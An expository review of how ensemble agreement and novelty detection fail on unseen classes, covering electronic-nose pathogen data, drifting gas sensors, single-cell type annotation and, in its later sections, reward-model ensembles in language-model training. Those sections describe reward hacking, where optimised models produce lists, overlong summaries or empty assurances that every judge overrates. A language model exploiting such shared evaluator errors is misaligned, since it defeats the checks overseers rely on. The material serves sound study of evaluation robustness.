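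*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) reports similar evidence from medicine, although all the ensemble members were networks. For skin conditions absent from training, an ensemble that mixed networks trained in two different ways outperformed every ensemble whose networks were all trained the same way.

### Where the precision of 0.9999 comes from

To test the gate, Siwek and colleagues set aside a fifth of each class, kept the labels on a few of the other readings, and hid the rest of the labels. They report that over 51 rounds of self-training, the gate accepted 7,960 labels for the readings whose labels were hidden, and only one was wrong, a precision of 0.9999.

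Every class in this pool had labelled examples. The total number of accepted readings also fits a pool of all six classes. Six classes of 330 readings make 1,980, and setting aside a fifth leaves 1,584. Labelling 15% of these leaves about 1,350 in the pool. The gate accepted 85.7% of them, or roughly 5,800 over the five divisions of the data. A second setting with fewer labels adds about 2,200, for a total of about 8,000. With only five classes, the total would have been about 6,600.

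The precision therefore shows that the gate rarely confuses one known class with another, but it doesn't measure how often the gate gives an unseen pathogen a known label, an error that no later stage can catch. The simulations of new classes don't measure this either, because they sent every incoming reading to the novelty test, whether or not the gate would have accepted it.

At the thresholds used in the table, the support vector machine accepted 16.5% of withheld-pathogen readings and the forest accepted 18.3%. As a rough estimate, both would accept about 3% of these readings if their errors were independent, and up to 16.5% if they made their errors on the same readings. Siwek and colleagues do not report how much the errors overlap. The gate's own threshold may also be stricter than those in the table, since the gate turned away 14% of known readings in the main test.

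The gate also depends heavily on the amount of labelled data. When only 3% of the available readings had labels, it accepted nothing. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 made it erratic. It accepted nothing in two of the five divisions, nearly everything in one, and a moderate share in the other two. The one wrong label came from this setting. Self-training hardly changed the accuracy in any setting, because accuracy started at about 98% or higher.

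### Requiring two novelty tests to agree

Siwek and colleagues apply two novelty tests to the readings that the gate rejects. The first is the Mahalanobis distance, and the second is a small network with 385 parameters that works directly on the fourteen sensor values. They train the network to separate real readings from artificial ones, which they make either by mixing the centres of two known classes or by moving real readings 1.8 to 3 times as far from their class centre. The system treats a reading as new only if both tests flag it.

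| Rule | Known readings flagged | Withheld-pathogen readings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Distance alone | 5.2% | 87.3% |
| Small network alone | 5.2% | 67.5% |
| Both must flag | 0.8% | 66.8% |

Requiring agreement cuts false alarms from about 5% to 0.8%, but raises the share of readings from unseen pathogens that are missed from 12.7% to 33.2%. If one reading in a hundred comes from an unseen pathogen, the distance alone would flag 87 new and 515 known readings out of 10,000, while the combined rule would flag 67 new and 79 known. Almost half of the flagged readings would then be new, instead of one in seven. Whether this is worth the extra misses depends on how the flagged readings are used, but the higher proportion is useful when they are to become training examples for a new class.

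Missed readings are the greater danger when deferring to a person, but deferring whenever either test flags a reading would help very little. In the table, this rule would detect 88.0% of the withheld-pathogen readings, only 0.7 points more than the distance alone, because the small network detects almost nothing that the distance misses. It would flag 9.6% of known readings. A stricter threshold on the distance alone would also reduce false alarms, but Siwek and colleagues don't report how many readings it would detect at a false-alarm rate of 0.8%.

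The average of 66.8% includes some much worse runs. In a simulation of each of the 25 combinations, the system was set to create a new class after collecting 20 flagged readings. It did so in 19 simulations, and the retrained classifiers then recognised 98.2% of fresh readings from the new class. In the other six, it never collected 20, although the stream contained 264 readings of the withheld pathogen, so the combined rule must have missed at least 93% of them.

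### When the sensors drift

The acorn results probably overstate how well novelty detection works. The readings of each class came from fifteen jars, but the data file doesn't record which reading came from which jar, so readings from the same jar may be in both the training and test sets. Known-class test readings would then resemble the training data more closely than readings from a new batch of acorns would.

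Siwek and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on data in which the sensors had changed. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) contains 13,910 measurements of six gases, taken with sixteen sensors over 36 months. Over such a period, sensors drift, meaning their response to the same gas under the same conditions changes gradually and unpredictably. Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset*, attribute this mainly to ageing of the sensor surface and to gases that stay bound to it.

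The measurements are split into ten chronological batches. Siwek and colleagues trained on nine batches and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each batch, and withheld one gas from training as the unseen class. Accuracy on the known gases fell to between 85% and 89%, and the ranking of the detectors reversed.

| Score | AUROC on acorns | AUROC on drift data |
|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | 0.971 | 0.628 |
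| Softmax confidence | 0.567 | 0.680 |
| Support vector machine | 0.958 | 0.715 |
| Random forest | 0.939 | 0.739 |
| Average of network and support vector machine | 0.952 | 0.768 |

Siwek and colleagues suggest that drift may have moved the test measurements relative to the class centres computed in training, but they note that their comparison doesn't isolate this cause. If they are right, a known gas measured with aged sensors is like the long B seed, far from its class centre but often still on the correct side of the boundary. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) treats such changes in the inputs and the arrival of new classes as two separate kinds of shift. Both can increase the distance from the training data, so drifted known gases can score as high as an unseen one. The classifiers can still agree on many of the known gases, which would leave their scores more useful than distance.

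Even the best score, that of the averaged classifiers, was unreliable. It ranged from 0.900 to 0.358 depending on which gas was withheld, and 0.358 is worse than guessing. Real use would probably be harder, because most of the tests allowed training on batches recorded after the test batch.

Siwek and colleagues tested four comparisons on the drift data, and none was statistically significant (each had an adjusted p-value of 0.88). With only six gases, none could have reached significance. They compared the detectors gas by gas with a signed-rank test, whose lowest possible p-value for six pairs is 0.031, even if one detector does better on all six. Correcting for four comparisons raises that to 0.125. The averaged classifiers beat feature distance on five of the six gases, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

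Besides drift, the second experiment also had a different network, with eight features instead of five, and a support vector machine with straight boundaries, whose confidence does not fade with distance from the training data. Changing the network alone can reverse such a ranking. Yang, Kim and Bahk compared detectors on image networks trained on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.636, compared with 0.788 for softmax confidence. With a Swin transformer, the distance had the higher average, 0.879 compared with 0.850. Their own detector adds a confidence score to a measure of whether the remainder $z_{\perp}$ points in the usual direction for the predicted class. It had the highest average over five combinations of network and training data, 0.849, but was not tested on drifting sensors.

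One proposed remedy for drift is to discard the signal's strength. In *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that drift mostly changes the length of the feature vector, while its direction identifies the gas. They therefore divide the features by that length before computing the Mahalanobis distance. For example, if an aged sensor halves the features (3, 4) to (1.5, 2), both become (0.6, 0.8) and the drift disappears. With a transformer network, their method reached an AUROC of 0.998 on ten gases in a wind tunnel, with four withheld at a time.

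That result is weak evidence about drift. Chen, Song and colleagues trained and tested at the same distance from the gas source each time, so they never tested the detector on a change in signal strength. The wind-tunnel data also have a flaw that Dennler and colleagues had found four years earlier. The experimenters recorded each gas in separate sessions, often weeks apart, so the state of the sensors reveals the session and therefore the gas. A simple classifier identified the correct gas 94.3% of the time from the first tenth of a second of each recording, almost twenty seconds before any gas was released. A novelty detector tested on these data may likewise be detecting an unfamiliar recording session instead of an unfamiliar gas.

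## Cell types missing from the reference atlas

Biologists also rely on agreement between classifiers when they identify the cells in a tissue sample. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active each gene is in each cell. Software then labels the cells by comparing their gene activity with a reference atlas, a collection of cells whose types experts have identified. The label space is the list of types in the atlas, so a cell whose type is missing from the atlas has no correct label.

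Reference atlases often lack cell types. Wang, Pisco and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging the Cell Ontology to classify unseen cell types*, report that even the largest datasets contained fewer than 5% of the 2,331 cell types in the Cell Ontology, a standard hierarchy ranging from broad groups to narrow subtypes.

### Two votes out of three

The Single-Cell Pediatric Cancer Atlas holds data on more than 700 samples from 55 types of childhood cancer. Hawkins, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *The Single-Cell Pediatric Cancer Atlas*, describe the software that labels the cells. It runs three methods:

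- SingleR correlates a cell's gene activity with that of reference samples.
- CellAssign uses marker genes, which are typically active in one type of cell.
- SCimilarity looks for the most similar cells in a collection of 7.3 million, taken from normal and diseased tissue.

If at least two methods agree, the cell gets a consensus label. Otherwise it gets the label "Unknown".

The methods can agree even when their answers differ, because their references divide cells more or less finely. For each pair of answers, the software finds the nearest type in the Cell Ontology that includes both, and accepts that type if it has fewer than 170 subtypes. Suppose the answers are "CD4+ T cell", "CD8+ T cell" and "B cell". The first two are the main kinds of T cell, so the nearest type that includes both is "T cell", which is specific enough. The nearest type that includes either of them and "B cell" is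 "lymphocyte", which is too general. The consensus is therefore "T cell". The limit has a few exceptions. For example, the software always accepts "neuron" and never accepts "blood cell".

Votes like this are common. *FOXR2 Targets LHX6+/DLX+ Neural Lineages to Drive Central Nervous System Neuroblastoma* assigns cells labels from mouse forebrain references when at least two of four methods agree, and *A transposase-derived gene required for human brain development* uses a majority vote of seven methods. *Consensus label propagation with graph convolutional networks* treats a label as "confident" when most tools agree on it.

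In the cancer atlas, the SingleR and CellAssign references contain only normal cells. Hawkins and colleagues accept that the consensus labels therefore can't reliably identify tumour cells, and suggest that cells labelled "Unknown" are likely to be malignant. That inference works only if the methods disagree about tumour cells.

Methods don't always seem to disagree about cells whose type is missing from the reference atlas. Tumour cells often have extra or missing stretches of chromosome, which the software estimates from gene activity. In a sample of neuroblastoma, a cancer of immature nerve cells, both the "Unknown" cells and the cells with the consensus label "neuron" had distinctly more of these changes than most other groups. Hawkins and colleagues take this as a sign of possible malignancy. If they are right, at least two methods agreed on a normal cell type for some of the tumour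 cells. The consensus labels also matched marker gene activity, but that check can't rule out this error, because a tumour cell may keep the markers of the tissue it came from.

The chromosome estimates cover only about half of the sequenced samples. They also need at least 100 normal cells for comparison, which the software selects by their consensus labels. If tumour cells mislabelled as normal got into that group, they could hide the chromosome changes that would identify them as tumour cells. The software limits this risk by choosing the cell types for comparison according to the diagnosis.

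SCimilarity also gives the distance from each cell to the closest cell in its collection. This distance is a novelty score, and a value above 0.05 can mean that the label is unreliable. The atlas includes the score in the data for each cell, but the vote uses only the labels.

A more direct remedy is to add the missing types to the reference. A related project did this for neuroblastoma, relabelling the cells with a reference that includes tumour cells. The new labels separate tumour cells from normal ones and leave far fewer cells unidentified. So far, the project has done this for two cancers.

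### Removing a type on purpose

To measure how software handles a missing cell type, researchers remove a known type from the reference and see what label its cells get. Abdelaal, Michielsen and colleagues (2019) did this with immune cells in *A comparison of automatic cell identification methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, using methods that can reject a cell by leaving it unlabelled. They expected T cells to be easy to reject when the reference contained none, and a single subtype of CD4+ T cell to be hard to reject when only that subtype was missing. For almost all the methods, the subtype was easier to reject than T cells as a whole.

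When researchers removed all T cells from the reference, a support vector machine with a reject option labelled almost all T cells "B cell". When they removed only the CD4+ T cells, it left 75.57% of those cells unlabelled, but that share fell to 10.53% when they also removed one of the two CD8+ subtypes.

The classifier rejects a cell when no label has a high enough probability. A CD4+ cell resembles both CD8+ subtypes about equally, so the probability is split between them and neither gets enough. When one subtype is removed, the probability is no longer split. The missing cells are the same in both tests, but in the first they lie between two known classes, like weed D, and in the second they lie on one side, like weed C.

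Different methods can also make the same mistake. Abdelaal and colleagues trained classifiers on mouse pancreas and tested them on mouse brain, where the correct response is to reject every cell. The support vector machine and scmapcell, which looks for a cell's nearest neighbours in the reference, both failed. Every label they gave a brain cell was "beta cell", the pancreatic cell that makes insulin. A vote between the two would have confirmed this label wherever both gave one. Two other methods rejected nearly all cells in this test and in three similar tests. One of them, scPred, is also a support vector machine, but it uses the kind of curved boundary that helped the electronic nose.

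*Evaluation of Cell Type Annotation R Packages on Single-cell RNA-seq Data* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested five methods that have an "unknown" option on simulated cells. SCINA, which uses marker genes, was the best at rejecting a cell type that had been removed from the reference. None of the five was among the most accurate methods overall. SingleR was among the most accurate, but it has no "unknown" option, so in the cancer atlas it votes for a known type even when none is right.

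In *Cell-type annotation with accurate unseen cell-type identification using multiple references*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2023) removed B cells from six reference datasets, then used those references to label a seventh dataset that contained B cells. All seven existing methods they compared, some of them variants of one another, labelled most of the B cells "CD4+ T cell". The researchers had set each method to reject the correct number of cells, so the methods must have rejected many cells of known types instead.

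This result puts a lower limit on false agreement. If three methods each give the same wrong label to more than half of the B cells, at least two of them must agree on it for more than a quarter of the cells, however little their mistakes overlap. If they make their mistakes on the same cells, they agree on the wrong label for more than half.

It is unknown how often several methods give a removed cell type the same wrong label. Abdelaal, Huang, Xiong and their colleagues scored each method separately and did not count these shared errors. Hawkins and colleagues do not report testing their consensus rule with a type removed. That rule therefore has no measured error rate on unseen types, even though *Sensitive detection of rare HIV-infected cells in the human brain*, for example, cites agreement with a vote of eight algorithms as a reason for confidence in its labels.

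### Models trained on different references

Xiong and colleagues built mtANN, a method that uses an ensemble to detect missing cell types. It selects genes from each reference dataset in eight ways and trains a neural network on each selection, so six references produce 48 networks. These networks differ in their training data and genes, not just in their random starting weights.

For each cell, mtANN computes three measures of uncertainty. $m_1$ is the average entropy of the networks' predictions, $m_2$ is the entropy of their averaged prediction, and $m_3$ is the entropy of the vote shares, which is high when the votes are divided. The program corrects $m_2$ and $m_3$ for types that occur in only some of the references. The ensemble's mutual information is $m_2 - m_1$, but mtANN instead rescales all three measures to run from 0 to 1 across the cells in the sample and averages them.

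An invented example with two labels shows the difference, before rescaling.

| Predictions of the networks | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | $m_3$ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give "T cell" 60% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Half give "T cell" 95%, half "B cell" 95% | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| All give "T cell" 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |

A vote or a threshold on mutual information would flag only the second cell, while mtANN would also give the first a fairly high score. No combination of the three measures would flag the third cell, because all the networks agree with high confidence.

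mtANN left most of the removed B cells unassigned and did much better on them than the existing methods. Xiong and colleagues ran 75 tests of this kind on blood and pancreas cells. The combined score beat each of the three measures more often than it lost, and $m_2$ was usually better than $m_1$. No single measure did well in every test. However, they compared the combined score only with single measures, never with $m_1$ and $m_2$ together, so the tests don't show how much the divided votes add to the other two.

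mtANN also sets its threshold automatically. It fits up to five bell curves to the scores and rejects the group of cells with the highest average score, along with any other group that averages at least 0.6. If a single curve fits best, it rejects nothing. In the test above, B cells made up 11% of the sample and mtANN rejected close to that share, while Seurat, a popular method, always rejects 20%. However, whenever two or more curves fit better than one, mtANN rejects at least one group, even if every cell belongs to a known type.

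Another problem with using several references is that laboratories may name the same cell type differently. One pancreas dataset used "PP" for the cells that the others called "gamma". Xiong and colleagues corrected this by hand. Without this correction, networks that recognised the same cell type could have appeared to disagree.

### Answering with a broader label

When a classifier can't decide between two subtypes, it can give the broader type that includes both. Theunissen, Mortier and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware single-cell annotation with a hierarchical reject option*, call this partial rejection, as opposed to full rejection, which leaves the cell "unknown". The probability of a broader type is the sum over its subtypes:

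$$P(\text{T cell} \mid x) = P(\text{CD4+} \mid x) + P(\text{CD8+} \mid x).$$

One version of the method starts from the most probable subtype and moves up the hierarchy until the probability reaches a threshold. On five datasets, partial rejection left substantially fewer cells unlabeled than full rejection did. Theunissen and colleagues did not test it on missing types, and they note that confidence scores are not well suited to detecting them.

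Whether a broader label helps with a missing cell type depends on where the classifier places cells of that type. The cases below are invented and use a threshold of 80%. In all of them, full rejection would label the cells "unknown".

| True type | In the reference? | Probabilities | Broader label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD4+ T cell | Yes | CD4+ 50%, CD8+ 45%, B cell 5% | T cell (95%) | Yes |
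| Plasmacytoid dendritic cell | No | Two other dendritic subtypes 50% and 40%, monocyte 10% | Dendritic cell (90%) | Yes |
| CD4+ T cell | No | Two CD8+ subtypes 48% and 47%, B cell 5% | CD8+ T cell (95%) | No |
| B cell | No | CD4+ 50%, CD8+ 45%, monocyte 5% | T cell (95%) | No |

Xiong and colleagues suggest the second case for a future version of mtANN. The broader label "dendritic cell" is correct because the cell resembles related cell types, and the label applies to all of them.

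In the last two cases, partial rejection is worse than full rejection. Full rejection would send the uncertain cell to a person, whereas partial rejection adds up the probabilities and produces a confident wrong label. The third case closely resembles the test in which the support vector machine left 75.57% of CD4+ cells unlabelled because it could not distinguish between two CD8+ subtypes. If the hierarchy had a "CD8+ T cell" level above those subtypes, partial rejection would probably have labelled many of these cells "CD8+ T cell".

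The consensus vote in the cancer atlas has the same weakness. If B cells were missing from the reference and two methods labelled a B cell "CD4+ T cell" and "CD8+ T cell", the consensus would be "T cell". Raising the limit of 170 subtypes to allow the correct label, "lymphocyte", would not help, because both answers already fall under "T cell". For a tumour cell, every normal cell type is wrong. If the methods chose two kinds of normal neuron, the consensus would be "neuron", and broader labels would only take in more normal cell types until they were too general to be useful.

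A hierarchy helps most when types that are close together in it have similar gene activity, which isn't always the case. Theunissen and colleagues found that training classifiers to follow a hierarchy made them less accurate on two fruit-fly datasets whose labels came from an anatomical ontology. They suspect the ontology did not reflect how similar the cells' gene activity was. In such a hierarchy, the known type most like a missing one may be in a different branch.

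Wang and colleagues use the hierarchy to give missing types their own labels. Their program, OnClass, assigns every type in the Cell Ontology a position in a numerical space, with related types close together. It then learns to map a cell's gene activity to the position of its type. A cell from a type with no training examples may land near the right position, because OnClass has already used the ontology to place that type near related ones.

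In tests on mouse cells, OnClass correctly labelled 97% of cells from 8 types that were missing from the training data and 89% of cells from 12. With a larger set of missing types, the share fell to 54%. In another test, where 30% of the types had no training examples, OnClass included the correct label in its top three answers for 56% of cells. It did better on missing types with many close relatives in the training data. OnClass can therefore label types that biologists have named but not yet collected examples of, but a type with no entry in the ontology still has no correct label.

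### Testing for novelty before labelling

*Conformal inference for reliable single cell RNA-seq annotation* (López-De-Castro, García-Galindo and colleagues, 2025) puts a novelty detector before the classifier, the reverse of the order in the electronic nose. The detector is a network that compresses a cell's gene activity and then reconstructs it. Because it is trained only on known types, it should reconstruct an unseen type badly.

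The threshold is set by comparing a new cell's reconstruction error with the errors of known cells held out from training. If 20 of 1,000 held-out cells have an error at least as large, the new cell's p-value is about 2%. Flagging every cell with a p-value of 5% or less will wrongly flag at most 5% of known cells on average, provided the new sample comes from the same source as the reference.

The classifier then gives each remaining cell a set of possible labels that should include the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. As with El-Yaniv and Wiener's unanimous answers, this guarantee fails if the true type isn't among the known labels. In tests on pancreas cells with six types missing from the reference, a detector set to flag very few cells missed many of the unseen types' cells, and the sets contained the true label less often than the chosen probability.

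The detector found most of the missing naive B cells in healthy lung tissue, even at strict thresholds. But these cells made up only 1.54% of the sample, so if the detector caught all of them at a 5% threshold, about three-quarters of the cells it flagged could still belong to known types.

In samples from lung cancer patients, the detector still found the missing cells, but it flagged more known cells than the threshold should allow. López-De-Castro and colleagues attribute this to the disease, which changes the gene activity of known immune cells much as ageing changes the readings of gas sensors. To detect such a change, they suggest checking the p-values of the whole sample. If the reference suits the sample, the p-values of known cells are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the cancer samples they were clearly uneven, which indicated that the guarantees no longer held.

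## Reward models that agree on outputs unlike their training data

In the cases so far, unfamiliar inputs reached the classifier by chance, as when a new pathogen or a tumour cell turned up in a sample. When a language model is trained against a reward model, the training pushes it towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. If several reward models wrongly give the same outputs high scores, the language model is likely to learn to produce those outputs.

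The scoring system is usually a *reward model*, a network that estimates how much people would like a language model's outputs. Engineers show people two outputs for the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train the network so that its scores $r$ predict these choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}.$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring output. Engineers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ outputs and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its outputs score higher. Both can lead to *reward hacking*, in which outputs get high scores without being what people want.

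A reward model outputs a number instead of picking a label from a list as a classifier does, so no label can be missing. The counterpart of an unseen class is a kind of output that the human preference data never covered, but that the reward model still scores. Engineers combine several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes on such outputs. The system can then lower the score of any output on which the models disagree, instead of deferring to a person.

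### Ensembles built from the same preferences

To test how far this works, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into a reward model five times, again varying the seed. This gave 25 reward models for each combination of three model sizes and three tasks: summarising forum posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are consistent with a news article.

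For the first two tasks, they also had to make the reward models' scores comparable. Only differences between scores affect the predicted preference, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predictions. Two equally accurate reward models could therefore score the same output 10 points apart. A small extra penalty in training prevents this by keeping the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

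The reward models performed almost identically on preference data like those used in training. The 25 largest ones for forum summaries predicted 71.4% of human choices on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them selected the best of 16 new summaries, they picked the same summary only 40% of the time if they came from different language models, and 57% of the time if they came from the same language model.

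Ensembles of five improved best-of-$n$ selection. The table gives the win rate, the share of prompts for which a larger reward model scored the selected output above an ordinary output from the same language model.

| Scores used for selection | Forum summaries (best of 64) | Assistant replies (best of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Average of five from the same language model | 87.3% | 80.5% |
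| Average of five from different language models | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| The same five, average minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |

The method in the last row, which penalises disagreement, did slightly worse than the plain average. It did slightly better on summaries with the smallest reward models. As in the ImageNet tests, averaging several networks helped, but using their disagreement added little.

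Reinforcement learning exposed mistakes that all the ensemble members shared. About 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the assistant's training data contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of its replies did. Forum summaries doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original post. The news summaries, which the reward models scored only for consistency with the article, became shorter and left out numbers, since this left fewer details that could be wrong. In each case, training against the individual members produced the same flaw.

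The long forum summaries are closer to an unseen class than the lists are, because the preference data included some lists but no summaries nearly as long. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, and every reward model extended this preference far beyond the lengths in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble can show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad outputs, but its members may all extrapolate in the same way far from the training data. The five seed classifiers also extrapolated in the same way on weed C.

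The evaluation may also have missed some reward hacking, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data and could share the ensemble's mistakes. Evaluation with a separate language model that was not trained on those data found more reward hacking.

### What two judges can and cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement misses such flaws. They use "judge" for any model that scores outputs. In simplified form, judge $j$ gives an output the score

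$$r_j = q + c + u_j,$$

where $q$ is the output's true quality, $c$ is an error that all the judges share, and $u_j$ is the judge's own error. Subtracting one judge's score from another's gives

$$r_1 - r_2 = u_1 - u_2.$$

The shared error $c$ cancels, so disagreement depends only on the judge-specific errors. The average score still contains all of $c$. An invented example with three outputs shows the effect.

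| Output | True quality | Shared error | Own errors | Scores | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 0 | +2 and −2 | 7 and 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Y | 3 | +4 | 0 and 0 | 7 and 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Z | 7 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 7 and 7 | 7 | 0 |

A rule that penalises disagreement would mark down X, even though X's average score is exactly right, and accept Y, the worst of the three. Y and Z have identical scores, so no calculation on those scores can distinguish them. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that moving any amount from $q$ to $c$ leaves every score unchanged, so finding the shared error requires outside information or extra assumptions.

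More judges reduce only the judge-specific part. If the errors are independent of one another, then for $J$ judges

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the average}) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

With a shared variance of 1 and a judge-specific variance of 4, the total variance is 5 for one judge, 1.8 for five and 1.2 for twenty, and it never falls below 1. The expected disagreement is $\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$, which would be the same if the shared variance were 100.

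Correlated errors also reduce the number of independent opinions that a panel provides. If the average correlation between the judges' errors is $\rho$, the panel is worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine language models, which makes them worth 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), where independent errors would predict fewer than one.

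### Optimisation finds the shared error

In this model, a judge is as likely to overrate a random output as to underrate it. But optimisation selects outputs for their high scores, so it favours those that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab show that when a system picks the highest-scoring of $K$ outputs, the judges overrate its choice by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, where $v$ is the variance of the average score's error. This holds if large errors are no more common than under a bell curve and the judges have no constant bias. In the example above, the limit for 64 outputs is 6.4 points with one judge and 3.9 with five.

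If all the variables are normally distributed, the shared error accounts on average for a fraction $\operatorname{Var}(c)/v$ of the selected output's overrating, which is 20% with one judge, 56% with five and 83% with twenty. The larger ensemble overrates its choices by less, but a larger share of the remaining overrating is error that disagreement can't detect.

Reward models can agree on outputs unlike their training data, even though Eisenstein and colleagues saw disagreement between reward models grow during reinforcement learning. The language model in their study was learning from a single reward model, so it could exploit errors specific to that model, and the other reward models disagreed about the results. When the whole ensemble supplies the score, outputs that only one member overrates gain much less, but outputs that all members overrate keep their full advantage.

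Reinforcement learning can push this further than selection, because it makes overrated outputs more common. Engineers usually limit how far the language model may move from its starting point by subtracting a penalty with strength $\lambda$. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known best solution to this trade-off:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

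where $\pi_0$ gives the probability of output $y$ before training and $\pi$ the probability afterwards. The reward model's error is part of $r$, so it enters as an exponent, and a weaker penalty magnifies it.

Suppose all outputs are equally good, and every judge scores them accurately except for one style, which appears in one output in 10,000 and which every judge overrates by two points. Training raises that style's share of outputs to 0.07% with $\lambda$ = 1, 0.5% with $\lambda$ = 0.5, and 69% with $\lambda$ = 0.2. The judges agree perfectly, so subtracting their disagreement from the score would change nothing. A test on the starting model's outputs would probably also miss the problem, because it would rarely include the overrated style. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, states that a reward model has to be reliable in the regions that "optimization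 will actively seek out".

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, observed this kind of collapse on school mathematics problems. They trained a small language model to write solutions that an evaluator would rate as correct, without giving the evaluator the true answers. Accuracy at first rose from about 30% to more than 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply, and the solutions filled with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

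They then averaged the judgements of four evaluators: the model in training and three fixed models from other families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model in training had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even when the solution was wrong. The evaluators differed in design and training data, so their shared weakness can't come from a common starting model, as it might in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles.

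A small amount of outside information helped much more. When Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in 10% of the evaluation prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with only 1% it declined slightly. This fits Afrin and Shihab's proof, since a known answer supplies information that the judges' scores lack. Tasks such as giving advice have no answer key, so known answers are harder to provide for them.

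### When an ensemble provably helps

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that ensembles can prevent reward hacking if the reward models are independent draws from the same training process, their scores are bounded, and their errors average to zero on each output. As the number of members $n$ grows, the true reward of a language model optimised against their average approaches what it would have been with a perfect reward model. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of members roughly halves it.

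If the errors don't average to zero, the result still converges, but to a language model optimised for the shared bias. Adding members then makes the outcome more predictable but doesn't correct the bias. Stronger optimisation also raises the number of members needed, because the constant in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' bound can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens. They did not test ensembles experimentally, and an engineer can't check whether the errors average to zero by comparing the members' scores, because the comparison doesn't reveal a shared error. Training members to disagree, as some of the image researchers did, would not remove an error that all the members keep.

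Ensembles are still useful when the conditions hold only partly. Afrin and Shihab tested an ensemble of five reward models on mathematics problems, with 32 candidate solutions per problem. The ensemble chose a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model did, and it overrated its choices less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores, including a penalty for disagreement, clearly chose better solutions than the plain average. The average picked a correct solution for only 10% of the test problems, although the candidates included one for about 37%. A very weak language model wrote the candidates, so these figures may not hold for stronger models.

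### Using distance instead of disagreement

Novelty detection can in principle catch an output that every reward model overrates, because it doesn't depend on their scores. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured the Mahalanobis distance between a language model's outputs after reinforcement learning and its outputs before. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, outputs that showed signs of reward hacking were much further from the earlier outputs than normal ones were.

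The hacked outputs stood out only in a specially trained feature space. Their reward model compresses each output into an internal representation that keeps what helps predict human preferences and discards as much else as possible. The hacked outputs did not stand out in the features of a standard reward model. Measuring distance failed to detect the dogs among the cats for the same reason.

Miao and colleagues also subtracted the distance from the reward during training. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting language model beat one trained on an ensemble's average score on 50.9% of helpfulness prompts and lost on 13.6%. Most of that advantage came from the new reward model, since a language model trained with it but without the distance penalty won on 49.2% and lost on 15.3%. GPT-4 also decided which outputs counted as reward hacking, so any flaw it fails to recognise would go uncounted.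 Reinforcement learning is meant to change the outputs, so a distance penalty may hold back good new outputs as well as bad ones, much as the novelty detector deferred needlessly on the long B seed.

### Unanimous errors when the right answer is on the list

Judges can also share an error about something their options do cover. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studies a system that answers multiple-choice medical questions by sampling eight answers from one language model. The system stops if the eight agree, and otherwise retrieves medical documents and tries again.

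All eight answers agreed in the first round on 55% to 59% of the questions in three standard collections, and the unanimous answer was wrong in 13.4%, 17.7% and 22.3% of these cases. In a fourth collection, written for experts, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The right answer was always among the options, so a missing label can't explain these errors. Eight samples from one model share its misconceptions. A different or better-informed model could have chosen the correct option, whereas no classifier limited to "cat" and "dog" could label an aeroplane correctly.

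Using different models helps more in some subjects than in others. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) asked four models from different developers to solve each problem separately. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on competition mathematics, 76.9% on graduate-level science and 70.2% on a broad knowledge test with ten options per question. In the science errors that Liu inspected, the models had applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

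Liu's formula for the share of questions on which $M$ models all give the same wrong answer separates two causes:

$$\text{unanimous errors} = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^M\big] \times s^M.$$

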